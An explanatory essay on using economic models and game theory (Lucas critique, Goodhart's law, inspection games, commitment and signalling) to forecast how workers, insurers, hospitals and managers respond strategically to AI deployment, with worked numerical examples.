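# Forecasting how people and institutions respond to AI deployment with economic models

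## What a strategic-response forecast is and how to set one up

A strategic-response forecast predicts what people and organisations will do after a change in what they gain or lose from their choices. Economists have made such forecasts for decades about taxes, regulation and monetary policy. Computer scientists started more recently, because an AI system that scores borrowers, sorts job applications or checks insurance claims gives the people it assesses a reason to behave differently. The usual tool is an economic model, which lists the parties, describes what each wants and can do, and calculates which of their choices are consistent with one another.

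A simpler kind of forecast holds behaviour fixed. The analyst takes records of what people did before, runs the new system on those records and reports the result. To see what this leaves out, write Y(d, a) for the outcome of interest, where d is 1 with the new system and 0 without it, and a stands for everyone's choices. People chose a₀ before the deployment and will choose a₁ after it. Then

Y(1, a₁) − Y(0, a₀) = [Y(1, a₀) − Y(0, a₀)] + [Y(1, a₁) − Y(1, a₀)]

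The first bracket is the fixed-behaviour forecast. The second is the effect of the response, which can be larger than the first and have the opposite sign.

Fort Knox, the Kentucky vault where the United States keeps much of its gold, is the textbook illustration. Nobody has ever robbed it, so an analyst who compared yearly spending on guards with the number of robberies would find no relation. An analyst who based policy on that result would recommend dismissing the guards.

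A gang of robbers will try to steal the gold if p(g) × V > C, where p(g) is the chance of success against g guards, V is the value of the gold it could take and C is the cost of trying, including prison. With today's guards, p is close to zero, so nobody tries. Without them, p would jump while V stayed the same, which could make an attempt worthwhile. The historical record contains no year with g near zero, so adding more years like those already in it would not help predict what happens without guards.

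The lack of correlation between guards and robberies is a *reduced-form estimate*, a measured relation between two quantities with no model of the choices behind it. The inequality is a (very small) *structural model*, a model of goals, costs and constraints that the analyst can solve again when the rules change. Its prediction for a Fort Knox without guards is a *counterfactual*, an outcome computed for a situation nobody has observed. Reduced-form estimates often rest on better data, and they work well when the coming change resembles changes already in the record. A structural model can also handle changes unlike those in the record, but it requires more assumptions (here, somebody has to supply p(g)), and even a correct one can stop being correct after deployment.

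### The Lucas critique and Goodhart's law

Lucas (1976) made the general argument in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, a critique of the large statistical models of the economy that governments then used to compare policies. The equations in such a model summarise the decision rules of households and firms, which are the best choices they can make given what they expect. A new policy changes what they should expect, so they adopt new rules, and the old equations no longer describe their behaviour. Lucas concluded that "any change in policy will systematically alter the structure of econometric models", which economists call the Lucas critique.

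Lucas praised the models' short-term forecasting record, which he attributed partly to forecasters refitting the equations as errors came in. But he argued that this record is no evidence that the models can compare policies. A model can forecast next quarter's spending accurately and still be useless for predicting what a different tax would do.

One of Lucas's examples uses the economists Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson's estimates of how much equipment firms buy in response to an investment tax credit. Their estimates rested on the implicit assumption that firms take every tax change to be permanent. But a government that uses the credit against recessions wants firms to see it as temporary, so that they bring purchases forward. With a cost of capital of 14 per cent a year and depreciation of 15 per cent, a permanent credit lowers the cost of using a machine for a year by only 29 cents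 per dollar of credit, because the discount on the purchase also reduces the machine's resale value. If the credit lasts one year, the firm still buys at a discount, but the machine's resale value afterwards returns to the full price of a used one, so the saving is $1.14. Firms that expect the credit to come back after about five years also delay some purchases, which adds another 17 cents to the difference between years with the credit and years without. The total is $1.31, about 4.5 times the saving under a permanent credit. For a credit that constantly returns but never lasts, the factor is about 7. Lucas expected a more realistic account of delays to shrink these figures somewhat, but still thought the true stimulus could be several times the published estimate.

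Lucas also proposed a remedy: estimate θ(λ), the way behaviour depends on the policy rule λ, instead of treating behaviour as a fixed set of parameters θ. Structural models are meant to do this. The remedy works only where people know the rule and the analyst knows that they do. Lucas saw no way to forecast responses to improvised, unannounced measures. This condition matters for AI systems because a hospital that cannot find out what an insurer's software checks for has to guess, and the forecaster then has to guess what the hospital believes.

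Charles Goodhart, a Bank of England economist, had made a looser version of this point a year earlier. The Reserve Bank of Australia traces the first reference to Goodhart's law to his paper for a conference in Sydney in July 1975, where he wrote that any "observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once somebody puts pressure on it "for control purposes". He was thinking of monetary regularities. *Problems of Monetary Management* (Goodhart, 1984), a reprint of the paper, examines Britain's troubled experience with the system of monetary control it adopted in 1971. His later encyclopedia entry, *Goodhart's law* (2018), explains that central banks in the early 1970s each targeted the measure of money that had moved most steadily with national income. By 1975 many of these relations had broken down, and the breakdown was worst for the measures the banks had picked.

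Most people know Goodhart's law in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Goodhart called his own version a throwaway line based on limited observation, unlike Lucas's critique, which rested on a worked-out theory. He also thought his law applied more broadly, because the people who set a target want to report success and may change their own conduct, or ignore manipulation by others, to do so.

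An analyst cannot use Goodhart's law alone to predict how far a relation will shift, or in which direction. That takes a model of who gains by shifting it and at what cost. In *Goodhart's law and machine learning*, Hennessy and Goodhart (2023) built such a model for people who alter the inputs to a prediction algorithm at a known cost.

### The parts of a model

Suppose an insurer buys AI software to review hospital bills. A *player* is anyone whose choices affect the result and who could choose differently. The first players here are the insurer and the hospital's billing department. An *action* is a choice open to a player, such as switching the software on or adding a diagnosis to a bill. A *payoff* is what a player gains minus what they give up, given everyone's choices. For example, what the billing department earns from an extra diagnosis depends on whether the insurer checks it. Payoffs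 can include things other than money, such as a doctor's time.

*Information* is what each player knows at the moment of choosing. *Timing* is the order of moves, and whether later movers see what earlier ones did. A *best response* is the choice that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the others do. An *equilibrium* is a set of choices that no player gains by changing alone, under stated assumptions about timing and information. In the simplest case, where everyone chooses at once, write uᵢ for player i's payoff, aᵢ* for that player's choice and a₋ᵢ* for the choices of all the others. The condition is then

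uᵢ(aᵢ*, a₋ᵢ*) ≥ uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ*) for every player i and every alternative aᵢ

Other assumptions give other kinds of equilibrium. In any of them, all the players can be worse off than they were before.

Some changes that follow a deployment are best responses to it, but others come from habit, mistakes or ignorance. A forecaster who confuses these causes will mispredict what people do next. People reverse a choice they made for a reward when the reward ends, but a habit continues at least for a while. Mistakes become less common with training or with software that catches them, and ignorance of a rule ends when somebody publishes it.

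It can be hard to tell carelessness from a sensible choice. League, Shepard and Wagner (2026), in *Fragmented Insurance and Billing Frictions*, studied insurance claims in Massachusetts and found that insurers often deny claims for services they predictably refuse to pay for, and that denials are especially common for routine, cheap services. They call this a puzzle because a fully informed billing department would not submit a claim that was bound to fail. Billing departments may be careless, or learning every insurer's rules may cost more than the small claims are worth, which would make it sensible to submit them without knowing the rules. These explanations lead to different forecasts of what happens when software makes the rules cheap to learn. Under the second, the hopeless claims should mostly disappear.

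The analyst also has to decide which prices and behaviour the model allows to change. A *partial-equilibrium* model solves for one market or one group and holds prices and behaviour elsewhere fixed. A *general-equilibrium* model lets everything adjust together. The difference is largest when many people adopt the same thing. A hospital that bills more thoroughly earns more, but if every hospital does so, insurers will raise premiums or bargain for lower rates, and the hospitals will lose part of the gain. Lee (2026), in *Position*, makes this point about the much-cited workplace experiments with generative AI. The experiments credibly estimate how the tools affect the workers who get them, but give little guidance on what happens to wages and employment when the tools spread.

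### The procedure

The steps below come in order, although most analysts go round more than once.

1. List the players. Start with the organisation that deploys the system and ask who will receive less money, who will have more work, and who can change the rules.
2. Write down each player's payoff before and after deployment, at first with everybody's old choices in place. A player whose payoffs do not change has no reason to move, until somebody else's move reaches them.
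3. Choose an equilibrium concept. In practice this means settling who moves first, who can make a binding commitment and who knows what.
4. Estimate the responses: how many hospitals would buy better billing software if refusals doubled, say, and how soon. The theory usually gives the direction. The size has to come from data.
5. Solve the model. Find choices that are best responses to one another, compute the outcome, and repeat with other plausible estimates, since a single solution hides how much depends on step 4.
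6. Test the result against events. Lee's advice for labour forecasts applies to all of them: state beforehand which outcome the forecast concerns, at what level (a worker, a firm, a whole economy) and over what period. Otherwise almost any result will seem to fit.

### An insurer that reviews hospital claims with AI

American hospitals translate the record of each patient's stay into standard diagnosis codes, a task called coding, and the codes largely determine what the insurer pays. A *secondary diagnosis*, a condition found in addition to the one that brought the patient in, can move the whole claim into a better-paid category. So when an insurer deploys AI to review claims, it changes the value of particular codes to particular people. Steps 1 and 2 of the procedure give something like this:

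| Player | Can choose | Payoff before the AI review | What the review changes | Likely response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insurer | Which claims to check, refuse or pay at a lower rate | Premiums, minus claims paid and reviewers' wages | Checking a claim becomes cheap | Check nearly all of them |
| Billing department | Which diagnoses to code, what evidence to attach, whether to appeal | Payments, minus coders' time | Thinly documented codes stop paying | Buy its own software, attach more, appeal more |
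| Clinicians | How fully to write up a case | Pay and time with patients, minus paperwork | More queries about their notes | Let software draft fuller notes |
| Patients | Which plan to join, whether to contest a bill | Care, minus premiums and their share of bills | More disputed bills, perhaps different premiums | Complain, change plan, delay care |
| Regulator | Disclosure rules, audits, limits on automated refusals | Lower spending and fewer complaints, minus the effort of enforcement | More disputes arrive | Demand disclosure or human review |

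Health insurers and hospitals both already use AI. A 2025 survey by American insurance regulators, cited by Digital Health Insights, found that 84 per cent of health insurers used AI or machine learning in some way, including to detect fraud and to decide in advance whether to cover a treatment. Every large health system in another recent survey reported using AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the notes, according to figures HIT Consultant took from a report by the nonprofit Peterson Health Technology Institute. One system billed 5 per cent more visits at the top level after it introduced scribes, and earned over $1,000 more per provider per month. Insurers have responded with automated *downcoding*, which means paying for a simpler service than the one billed. They are also cutting their payment rates, according to TechTarget's article on the same report.

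We can also start to fill in the regulator's row. In March 2026, the American Hospital Association (2026) wrote to the head of the federal agency that runs Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans. The association asked for limits on automated payment reductions, disclosure of insurers' AI use and independent review by physicians when an insurer refuses coverage.

The best-known estimate of the cost of AI-assisted hospital billing comes from insurers, who are one side of the dispute over it. *Hospitals say they're losing the AI billing war* (Emerson, 2026) reports a study by the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, a federation of insurers. The association estimates that AI-assisted coding in hospitals helped add $942 million to its members' costs through 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *Blue Cross Blue Shield Group Says Hospital AI Coding Tools Helped Add...* (2026), the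 period begins in 2023, and about 70 per cent of the sum, some $650 million, came from secondary diagnoses that moved claims into higher-paying categories. One example is anaemia after major bowel surgery, which software can pick up from a single laboratory value. The insurers found no matching change in patients' care. The hospital association replied that the analysis lacks the context needed to judge the tools.

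Added costs concentrated where there is most money to gain can look like a strategic response without being one. The American Hospital Association's *Fact Sheet* (2026) points to revised coding guidelines, which would have raised the figures even without AI, and accuses insurers of inflating diagnoses when they bill the government. The research firm Trilliant Health also found more intensive coding after AI arrived, but suggested that doctors may have under-coded in the past, according to HFMA, the association of hospital finance managers. The firm named incomplete notes, poor coding practice and fear of the False Claims Act, the law against false bills to the government. The first two are errors or habits, which software corrects whatever the reward, while under-coding out of fear of the Act is strategic because it is a best response to a legal penalty. Makers of the billing tools interviewed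 for LaPointe's *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree* (2026) blame the payment system rather than AI.

The evidence indicates that both sides use AI and that coding has become more intensive. It does not establish how much of the increase the tools caused or who is responding to whom. Insurers describe their automated reviews as a defence against aggressive coding, while the American Hospital Association's *Should You Automate to Resolve Health Claim Denials?* (2025) presents hospital software as the answer to a rising number of denials. Neither account isolates the effect of an insurer's AI review on what hospitals then submit, which is the quantity needed for the table, so the numbers in the following example are invented.

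A hospital group sends an insurer 10,000 claims a year with a secondary diagnosis that adds $1,000 to each claim. The insurer pays all of these additions, a total of $10 million. It then tests a review program, priced at $0.5 million a year, on last year's claims. The program rejects 30 per cent of them for thin documentation. If behaviour does not change, the additional payments fall to $7 million, and the insurer saves $2.5 million a year after paying for the program.

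The hospital group also has a choice. For $1.2 million a year, it can buy coding software that attaches the laboratory results and notes the review program checks for, which cuts rejections to 5 per cent. The software also finds 1,000 more stays to which the diagnosis applies. If the insurer does not review claims, the software brings in $1 million, which is less than it costs. If the insurer does review them, the software raises the group's net income from these claims from $7 million to $9.25 million (payment for 95 per cent of 11,000 claims, less the price of the software).

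| | Hospital group does not buy software | Hospital group buys software |
|---|---|---|
| Insurer does not review | Insurer spends 10.00; hospitals net 10.00 | Insurer spends 11.00; hospitals net 9.80 |
| Insurer reviews with AI | Insurer spends 7.50; hospitals net 7.00 | Insurer spends 10.95; hospitals net 9.25 |

(Millions of dollars a year.)

So the hospital group buys the software, and the insurer ends up spending $0.95 million more than before it deployed its program. In terms of the equation near the beginning, the fixed-behaviour forecast was −2.5 and the response added 3.45. Better documentation alone accounts for 2.5 of that response, which cancels the whole forecast saving. The insurer still has no reason to switch its program off, because with the hospital software in place, that would raise its spending from $10.95 million to $11 million. The lower right cell is therefore an equilibrium,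 even though both sides are worse off there than where they began. Their combined loss of $1.7 million equals the price of the two programs.

By testing its program on last year's claims, the insurer made the most common set-up error, which is to ignore how the other side will adapt. Those claims came from people who had no reason to expect the program. The error is easy to miss because the trial used real claims and a real program and produced a measured rejection rate. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, argue that most AI development has the same flaw, since developers train and test systems against a world that does not react. They add that the harder a system exploits a pattern in old data, the sooner other people have reason to abandon it. In the insurer's case, the hospital group would have kept its $1.2 million if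 the program had rejected 5 per cent of claims instead of 30.

The forecast is still incomplete after the hospital is added. If the insurer can recover its loss by bargaining for lower rates at the next contract, the hospital software is worth less than the table implies, and a regulator who restricts automated refusals changes the entire bottom row. Even with only two players, the forecast depends on whether the insurer can commit in advance, which the table does not show. The insurer would be $0.95 million better off in the upper left cell, and it could stay there by making a binding promise, before the hospital group decides, not to review claims with AI. If it cannot bind itself, the hospital group should expect it to use AI review and should buy the software.

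## Choosing an equilibrium concept

The insurer in the last example would have done better if it could have committed to a strategy before the hospital group moved. The choice of equilibrium concept includes assumptions about whether a player can commit in this way and how well the players reason. Two analysts who agree on every payoff can therefore make different forecasts if they choose different concepts.

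A small game makes the differences concrete. A worker uses an AI system to draft items such as invoices, and each draft is wrong with probability e. The worker can check a draft at a cost of 2 in time and attention, and a check finds and corrects any error. The manager can audit a finished item at a cost of 3. An audit that finds an unchecked error prevents the damage and costs the worker 100, in lost pay and standing, none of which goes to the manager. An error that slips past both of them costs the manager 100. The expected costs per item are:

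| | Manager does not audit | Manager audits |
|---|---|---|
| Worker checks | Worker 2; manager 0 | Worker 2; manager 3 |
| Worker does not check | Worker 0; manager 100e | Worker 100e; manager 3 |

Economists call this an inspection game, and have used the same structure to study arms control, tax audits and fare dodging.

The least demanding concept is a *dominant strategy*, a choice that is a best response whatever the others do. An audit costs 3 and saves the manager at most 100e, so the manager should never audit if e is below 0.03. A check costs 2 and saves the worker at most 100e, so the worker should never check if e is below 0.02. The insurer's AI review was also a dominant strategy, since it saved $2.5 million if the hospitals had no software and $50,000 if they did. These forecasts are the safest because the analyst needs no theory of what the players believe about one another.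 But at e = 0.10, neither player in the checking game has a dominant strategy, because the worker wants to check only if an audit is likely and the manager wants to audit only if a check is unlikely.

### Nash equilibrium

In a *Nash equilibrium*, every player best-responds to the others and nobody can commit in advance. At e = 0.10, no pair of definite choices is an equilibrium. If the worker always checks, the manager stops auditing. The worker then stops checking, and the manager starts auditing again. In equilibrium, the worker checks and the manager audits at frequencies that leave each of them indifferent between acting and not acting.

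Let a be the share of items the manager audits and c the share the worker checks. The worker is indifferent when a check costs as much as the expected fine:

2 = 100 × e × a, so a = 0.02/e

The manager is indifferent when an audit costs as much as the expected loss from not auditing:

3 = 100 × e × (1 − c), so 1 − c = 0.03/e

At e = 0.10, managers audit 20 per cent of items and workers check 70 per cent. An error slips through if the draft is wrong, the worker does not check it and the manager does not audit it, which happens to 0.10 × 0.30 × 0.80 = 2.4 per cent of items. These rates can hold across a large firm without any individual randomising, if some people check and others do not, and neither side can tell which items the other has looked at.

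Suppose a better AI system lowers e to 0.02. With behaviour held fixed, the forecast error rate is 0.02 × 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.48 per cent, a fivefold improvement. But an audit now costs more (3) than the expected loss it prevents (at most 2), so managers stop auditing. Workers then have no reason to check, and no errors are caught. The actual rate is 2.0 per cent, about four times the forecast and only slightly better than before.

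The path between these points is not smooth. For any e above 0.03, the rate of errors that slip through is

e × (0.03/e) × (1 − 0.02/e) = 0.03 − 0.0006/e

The share that slips through falls towards 1 per cent as e approaches 0.03, but audits stop once e drops below that. Cutting the AI's error rate from 3.1 to 2.9 per cent would therefore raise the share that slips through from 1.1 to 2.9 per cent. The jump is this sharp only if every worker and manager has the same costs. In a firm where costs differ between people, the rise would be more gradual.

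The result is different again without a manager. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models a worker who takes the full downstream loss from an error into account when deciding how long to search each draft. In its example, finding an error takes five minutes on average, fixing it takes ten, and an error that escapes wastes 600 minutes later on. Searching stops being worthwhile once the chance that an error remains falls to 5/(600 − 10), or 0.85 per cent. Errors therefore escape at a rate of 0.85 per cent whether the AI is wrong 10 per cent of the time or 1 per cent. A better AI saves checking time but doesn't make the finished work more accurate until it is good enough for the worker to stop checking. Errors in finished work don't fall in proportion to errors in drafts in either model.

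### Commitment

In a *Stackelberg equilibrium*, one player commits first, anticipating how the others will respond. Suppose the manager can commit to an audit rate. At e = 0.10, a rate slightly above 20 per cent makes the worker check every item. No errors get through, and the manager's cost is about 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 per item, compared with 3 in the Nash equilibrium.

At e = 0.02, the manager would have to audit everything to make the expected fine equal the cost of a check, and that would cost her 3. Letting the errors through costs her 2, so she does that instead. The better AI has raised her cost from 0.6 to 2.0, but total cost falls from 2.6 (her 0.6 plus the worker's 2) to 2.0 because the worker no longer checks. The manager's cost peaks at about 2.4 when e is about 0.024, where she stops auditing. Her cost returns to 0.6, its level at a 10 per cent error rate, only when the AI's error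 rate falls to 0.6 per cent.

Under Nash assumptions, the same improvement lowers her cost from 3 to 2. The analyst therefore has to decide whether this manager can commit before saying whether better AI helps her.

*Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) treats the inspector who announces a strategy and sticks to it as a natural case. An announcement alone does not commit the manager, though. Once the workers all check, every audit wastes 3, so she will be tempted to skip audits if she is free to. A published rule that is hard to revoke would bind her, as would software that picks items at random and that she cannot override. An organisation that deploys a scoring model often leads in this sense because people see the rule before they respond. If it keeps refitting the model to the resulting behaviour, it may instead settle at *performative stability*, where the rule is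 the best fit to the data its own deployment produces.

The party being checked can also lead. *Commitment versus Flexibility* (Leshem) studies enforcement games in which the enforcer acts after observing the offence. Earlier work had dismissed this case, reasoning that an offender cannot credibly commit to breaking the rules. In the checking game, workers might visibly configure their software to approve 30 per cent of drafts unread. At e = 0.10, that share is just low enough that auditing is not worthwhile. The workers' cost falls from 2 to 1.4 per item, and 3.0 per cent of items contain an undetected error.

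### Limited reasoning

In the Nash equilibrium, each player's behaviour depends only on the other's payoffs. If the firm doubles the fine to 200, the audit rate needed to keep workers indifferent halves to 10 per cent, but workers still check 70 per cent of items, so the rate of errors that slip through rises from 2.4 to 2.7 per cent. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) reviews the research on this "paradox of penalties". In laboratory experiments, higher punishments reduce inspection, as the theory predicts, but offenders respond to penalties more than it predicts.

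*Quantal response equilibrium* can accommodate that. People choose better options more often than worse ones, but not always, and everyone takes the others' mistakes into account. In the usual version, the chance of checking is

1 / (1 + exp(−λ × gain from checking))

where λ measures how sensitive people are to payoffs. At λ = 0 they choose at random, and as λ grows the result approaches a Nash equilibrium. The manager's audits follow the same formula. With λ = 1 (an invented value) and e = 0.10, solving the two equations together gives 77 per cent checked, 32 per cent audited and 1.5 per cent slipping through. Doubling the fine now raises checking to 85 per cent, cuts audits to 19 per cent and lowers the rate of errors that slip through to 1.2 per cent. The price of this flexibility is another number to estimate, and an analyst who can pick λ after seeing the data can fit almost anything.

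| Assumption | Errors slipping through, e = 0.10 | Manager's cost per item | Errors slipping through, e = 0.02 | Manager's cost per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour stays at the old Nash rates | 2.4% | 3.0 | 0.48% | 1.1 |
| Nash equilibrium | 2.4% | 3.0 | 2.0% | 2.0 |
| Manager commits first | 0% | 0.6 | 2.0% | 2.0 |
| Worker commits first | 3.0% | 3.0 | 2.0% | 2.0 |
| Quantal response, λ = 1 | 1.5% | 2.5 | 1.3% | 1.9 |

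*Level-k* models suit the first weeks of a deployment, before anyone has experience to learn from. A level-0 player follows some simple habit, a level-1 player best-responds to level 0, a level-2 player best-responds to level 1, and so on. Suppose that at e = 0.10 level-0 workers check everything, as they were trained to, and level-0 managers audit half of all items. A level-1 manager expects workers to have checked every draft, so she never audits. A level-2 worker expects no audits, so he never checks. If a level-1 manager supervises level-2 workers, the errors in 10 per cent of drafts all go uncaught. The forecast depends heavily on the starting habit and on how many people reason at each level, both of which are hard to observe in advance.

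People may also reason well from false beliefs. Lijo tested this on AI reviewers, not people, by asking them to check AI-written briefs against company filings. When a reviewer was told that the drafter's error rate was a tenth of its true value, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5 per cent of briefs instead of none. A person who stops checking also stops seeing errors, so a mistaken belief can last. This is called a *self-confirming equilibrium*.

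Assuming that applicants are fully rational can make a scoring model too strict or too lax. *Beyond Rational Illusion* (Lv, Mao et al., 2026) shows that a model designed to withstand fully rational applicants rejects good candidates when the expected manipulation does not happen, and accepts bad ones when applicants, fearing rejection, manipulate more than is rational.

### The cost of motivating oversight

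Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School studied the checking problem as a question about pay. Their 2025 paper describes a "human-AI contracting paradox", in which a more reliable AI makes it more expensive to keep humans vigilant. The checking game shows why. Suppose that, instead of fining workers, the firm pays a bonus B for every correct item. A check raises the chance of a correct item from 1 − e to 1, so the worker checks only if

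B × e ≥ 2, or B ≥ 2/e

The bonus must be 20 at e = 0.10, 100 at e = 0.02, and 2,000 at e = 0.001. Since a worker who checks always gets the item right, the firm pays this amount on every item to get effort worth 2. The committed manager's audit bill, 0.06/e, also rose as e fell, but she could avoid the increase by raising the fine, if the law and the worker's savings allowed it.

*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) generalises the result. If pay is never negative and rises linearly with the number of correct items, the expected payment needed to sustain a given level of effort grows at least as fast as 1/e as e approaches zero. More elaborate formulas, including bonuses for overall accuracy and pay based on agreement with other workers, can slow the growth, but the payment still rises without limit.

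According to Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, firms facing this cost may rationally delay adopting advanced AI, rely on the AI alone and accept occasional failures, or prefer a less reliable system that keeps people engaged. Athey, Bryan and Gans had earlier reached a result like the last of these in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2020), finding that an organisation that wants human effort may invest less in making its AI reliable. Bastani and Cachon's analysis also favours AI that is predictably good at some tasks and predictably bad at others, because workers then know which tasks to check.

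Yin and colleagues propose solving this by having the firm plant errors in the AI's output on a random share of items and pay workers a bonus for each planted error they correct. The reward for effort then depends on the planting rate, which the firm controls, and no longer on e. In the checking game, planting errors in slightly more than 2 per cent of items, with a fine of 100 for missing one, would make workers check everything, however good the AI became. The manager would not need to pay for audits, since she knows where the planted errors are. The scheme works only if workers cannot distinguish planted errors from real ones.

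Firms should not necessarily want to preserve universal checking. At e = 0.02, checking an item costs 2 and prevents an expected loss of 2. Below that error rate, universal checking costs more than the errors it prevents, so dropping it is efficient. The case for preserving it has to rest on harm that the manager's loss of 100 per error leaves out, such as an injury to a patient. Economists call harm that falls on someone other than the decision-maker an *externality*.

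### Measured effort beside AI

Experiments support the prediction that people try less when the AI is good. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, had 181 professional recruiters assess 44 job applications each, and randomly varied the quality of the AI recommendations they received. Recruiters with the better AI spent less time on the applications and judged them less accurately than those with the worse one. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, found in an online fact-checking experiment that people reduced their effort when the AI was confident. People also gave the AI's predictions too little weight, mainly because they overrated their own judgement. Agarwal and colleagues found that the best policy was to automate the cases where the AI was confident and leave the uncertain ones to people, and that showing people the AI's predictions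 on those uncertain cases then added almost nothing.

Pay affects this behaviour, but the form of pay matters. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, start from a worker who earns γ for a right answer, loses β for a wrong one and spends effort worth λ on solving a problem unaided (a different λ from the one above). Such a worker accepts the AI's answer if

P(AI right) ≥ P(human right) − λ/(γ + β)

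If a correct answer earns 6 pence, a wrong one carries no penalty and effort is worth a penny, people would defer to an AI up to 17 percentage points less accurate than themselves. In an experiment, 180 people classified distorted images. One group earned a flat 6 pence for each correct answer. The other two earned 3 pence, plus a bonus for solving an image correctly on their own. One of these groups could earn a 3 pence bonus on any image, and the other could earn a 6 pence bonus only on images where the AI was unsure. Paying for independent work significantly reduced over-reliance on the AI. The bonus limited to images where the AI was unsure improved accuracy, while the bonus on every image encouraged people to pursue it at the expense of good answers.

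In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), by contrast, a bonus for accuracy alone neither raised raters' overall accuracy nor reduced their over-reliance on the AI. This result fits Bastani and Cachon's argument, since such a bonus rewards effort only when the AI is wrong. It also fits the simpler explanation that the raters were already doing as well as they could.

Two studies fall outside the checking game's assumptions. Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better* describes research by Alex Moehring and collaborators in which radiologists did about as well on average with an AI tool as without it, although the AI alone outperformed roughly three-quarters of them. The radiologists responded to the tool but treated its reading as independent of their own when both came largely from the same information, a mistake that no change in pay would correct. *AI Assistance for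 Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested a tool that helps people review court cases in which the defendant never responded. Reviewers spent over 25 per cent less time on each requirement, and their accuracy rose by 6.0 per cent.

The court tool lowered the cost of checking rather than making checking seem unnecessary. If the cost of a check in the checking game were halved to 1, a committed manager at e = 0.02 would have to audit only half of all items. Those audits would cost her 1.5, less than the 2 she loses by letting errors through, so she would resume audits and the workers would check everything. An analyst forecasting how an AI tool will affect oversight therefore needs to know whether the tool changes the error rate, the cost of checking or both.

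### Hidden information

So far both players have known each other's payoffs. When they do not, the standard concept is *perfect Bayesian equilibrium*, in which each player chooses the best response given their beliefs and updates those beliefs by the rules of probability after seeing what others do. A *signalling equilibrium* is a special case in which an action reveals hidden information about the player who takes it, because the action is harder or more expensive for some types of player than for others.

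Suppose some workers are experts who spot AI errors without effort, but the manager cannot tell who they are. At e = 0.10, an ordinary worker costs her 3 per item in audits and missed errors, while a known expert would cost her nothing. She offers anyone who passes a difficult test a bonus of 2 per item and an end to audits. Over 1,000 items, an expert gains 2,000 by passing. An ordinary worker would gain 4,000, because without audits he could also stop checking. If preparing for the test costs an expert 500 and an ordinary worker 5,000, only experts take it, and the manager is right to trust the result. If an AI tutor cuts the ordinary worker's cost to 3,000, everyone passes and the manager can no longer tell who is an expert. A forecaster should look for this concept's conditions wherever an institution relies on effort as evidence, as with cover letters and grant applications.

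Beliefs matter even when nobody sends a signal. *Artificial Intelligence in Team Dynamics* (Cheng, Dogan and Yildirim, 2025) models a team whose members work in sequence. Each member sees whether the previous one made an effort, but can't tell whether that member was a human or an AI. The manager sees only whether the project succeeds, and pays only if it does. She publicly commits to a probability of replacing each worker with an AI that never shirks and costs the same as human effort.

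In an illustrative example, three workers act in turn, and each can make an effort at a cost of 1. The project succeeds with probability 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 or 0.8 when zero, one, two or three of them make an effort, and wages are paid only if it succeeds. Without AI, a worker who sees the previous one shirk will shirk too. If the last worker shirks, the chance of success drops from 0.8 to 0.4, so a wage w is enough if 0.8w − 1 ≥ 0.4w, which gives a minimum of 2.50. If the middle worker shirks, the last one follows and the chance drops to 0.2, so 1/(0.8 − 0.2) = 1.67 is enough. If the first worker shirks, both others follow and the chance drops to 0.1, so 1/(0.8 − 0.1) = 1.43 is enough.

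With these numbers, the manager does best to replace the last worker 55 per cent of the time and the first 45 per cent. The middle worker now has a 55 per cent chance of being followed by an AI, which would work even if the middle worker shirked. Shirking would leave the chance of success at 0.55 × 0.4 + 0.45 × 0.2 = 0.31, so the middle worker's required wage rises to 1/(0.8 − 0.31) = 2.04. The first worker's wage rises to 1.67 and the last worker's stays at 2.50. The manager's expected cost is 4.27, compared with 4.48 without AI and 4.33 if she always replaced the same end worker.

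In the three-person model, the manager may leave some AI capacity unused and never replaces the middle worker, who passes on the information that deters the others from shirking. This result depends on workers being unable to recognise an AI colleague. Bastani and Cachon also find that reliable AI raises the price of human effort, but in their model this is because the AI seldom errs, so effort is seldom needed. In the team model, the reason is that an AI colleague reduces the damage from shirking and does not punish it. A firm could therefore face the team problem even if no human reviewed the AI's work.

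### Markets and repeated dealings

A *competitive equilibrium* is a set of prices at which buyers want exactly as much as sellers offer, when each participant is too small to affect the price. The concept suits the labour market as a whole, but not one manager and one worker within it. If better AI leads thousands of firms to cut back on checking, reviewers' pay should fall. Checks then cost less than 2, so some firms that would have stopped checking continue. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) asks whether prices would still reflect what people want if AI agents did the shopping. They would if the market is large and the agents' mistakes are independent and average zero. If many agents share a bias towards one marketplace, prices reflect that bias.

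*Repeated games* suit players who deal with each other again and again. Suppose workers can see last month's audit rate, and check everything as long as it was just above 20 per cent. If it ever falls short, they return to the Nash equilibrium for good. At e = 0.10, a manager who keeps auditing pays 0.6 per item every month. One who stops pays nothing this month and 3 per item from then on. Let δ be the value she places on next month's costs relative to this month's. Auditing is better if

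0.6/(1 − δ) ≤ 3δ/(1 − δ), or δ ≥ 0.2

Even a rather impatient manager passes this test, so a visible record can replace a formal commitment. But repetition also permits many other outcomes. Collina, Arunachaleswaran and Jagadeesan (2025) note in *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems* that a repeated pricing game has approximate equilibria at every price level from the lowest possible to the highest. A forecaster who assumes only that the players are in a repeated-game equilibrium therefore rules out very few outcomes.

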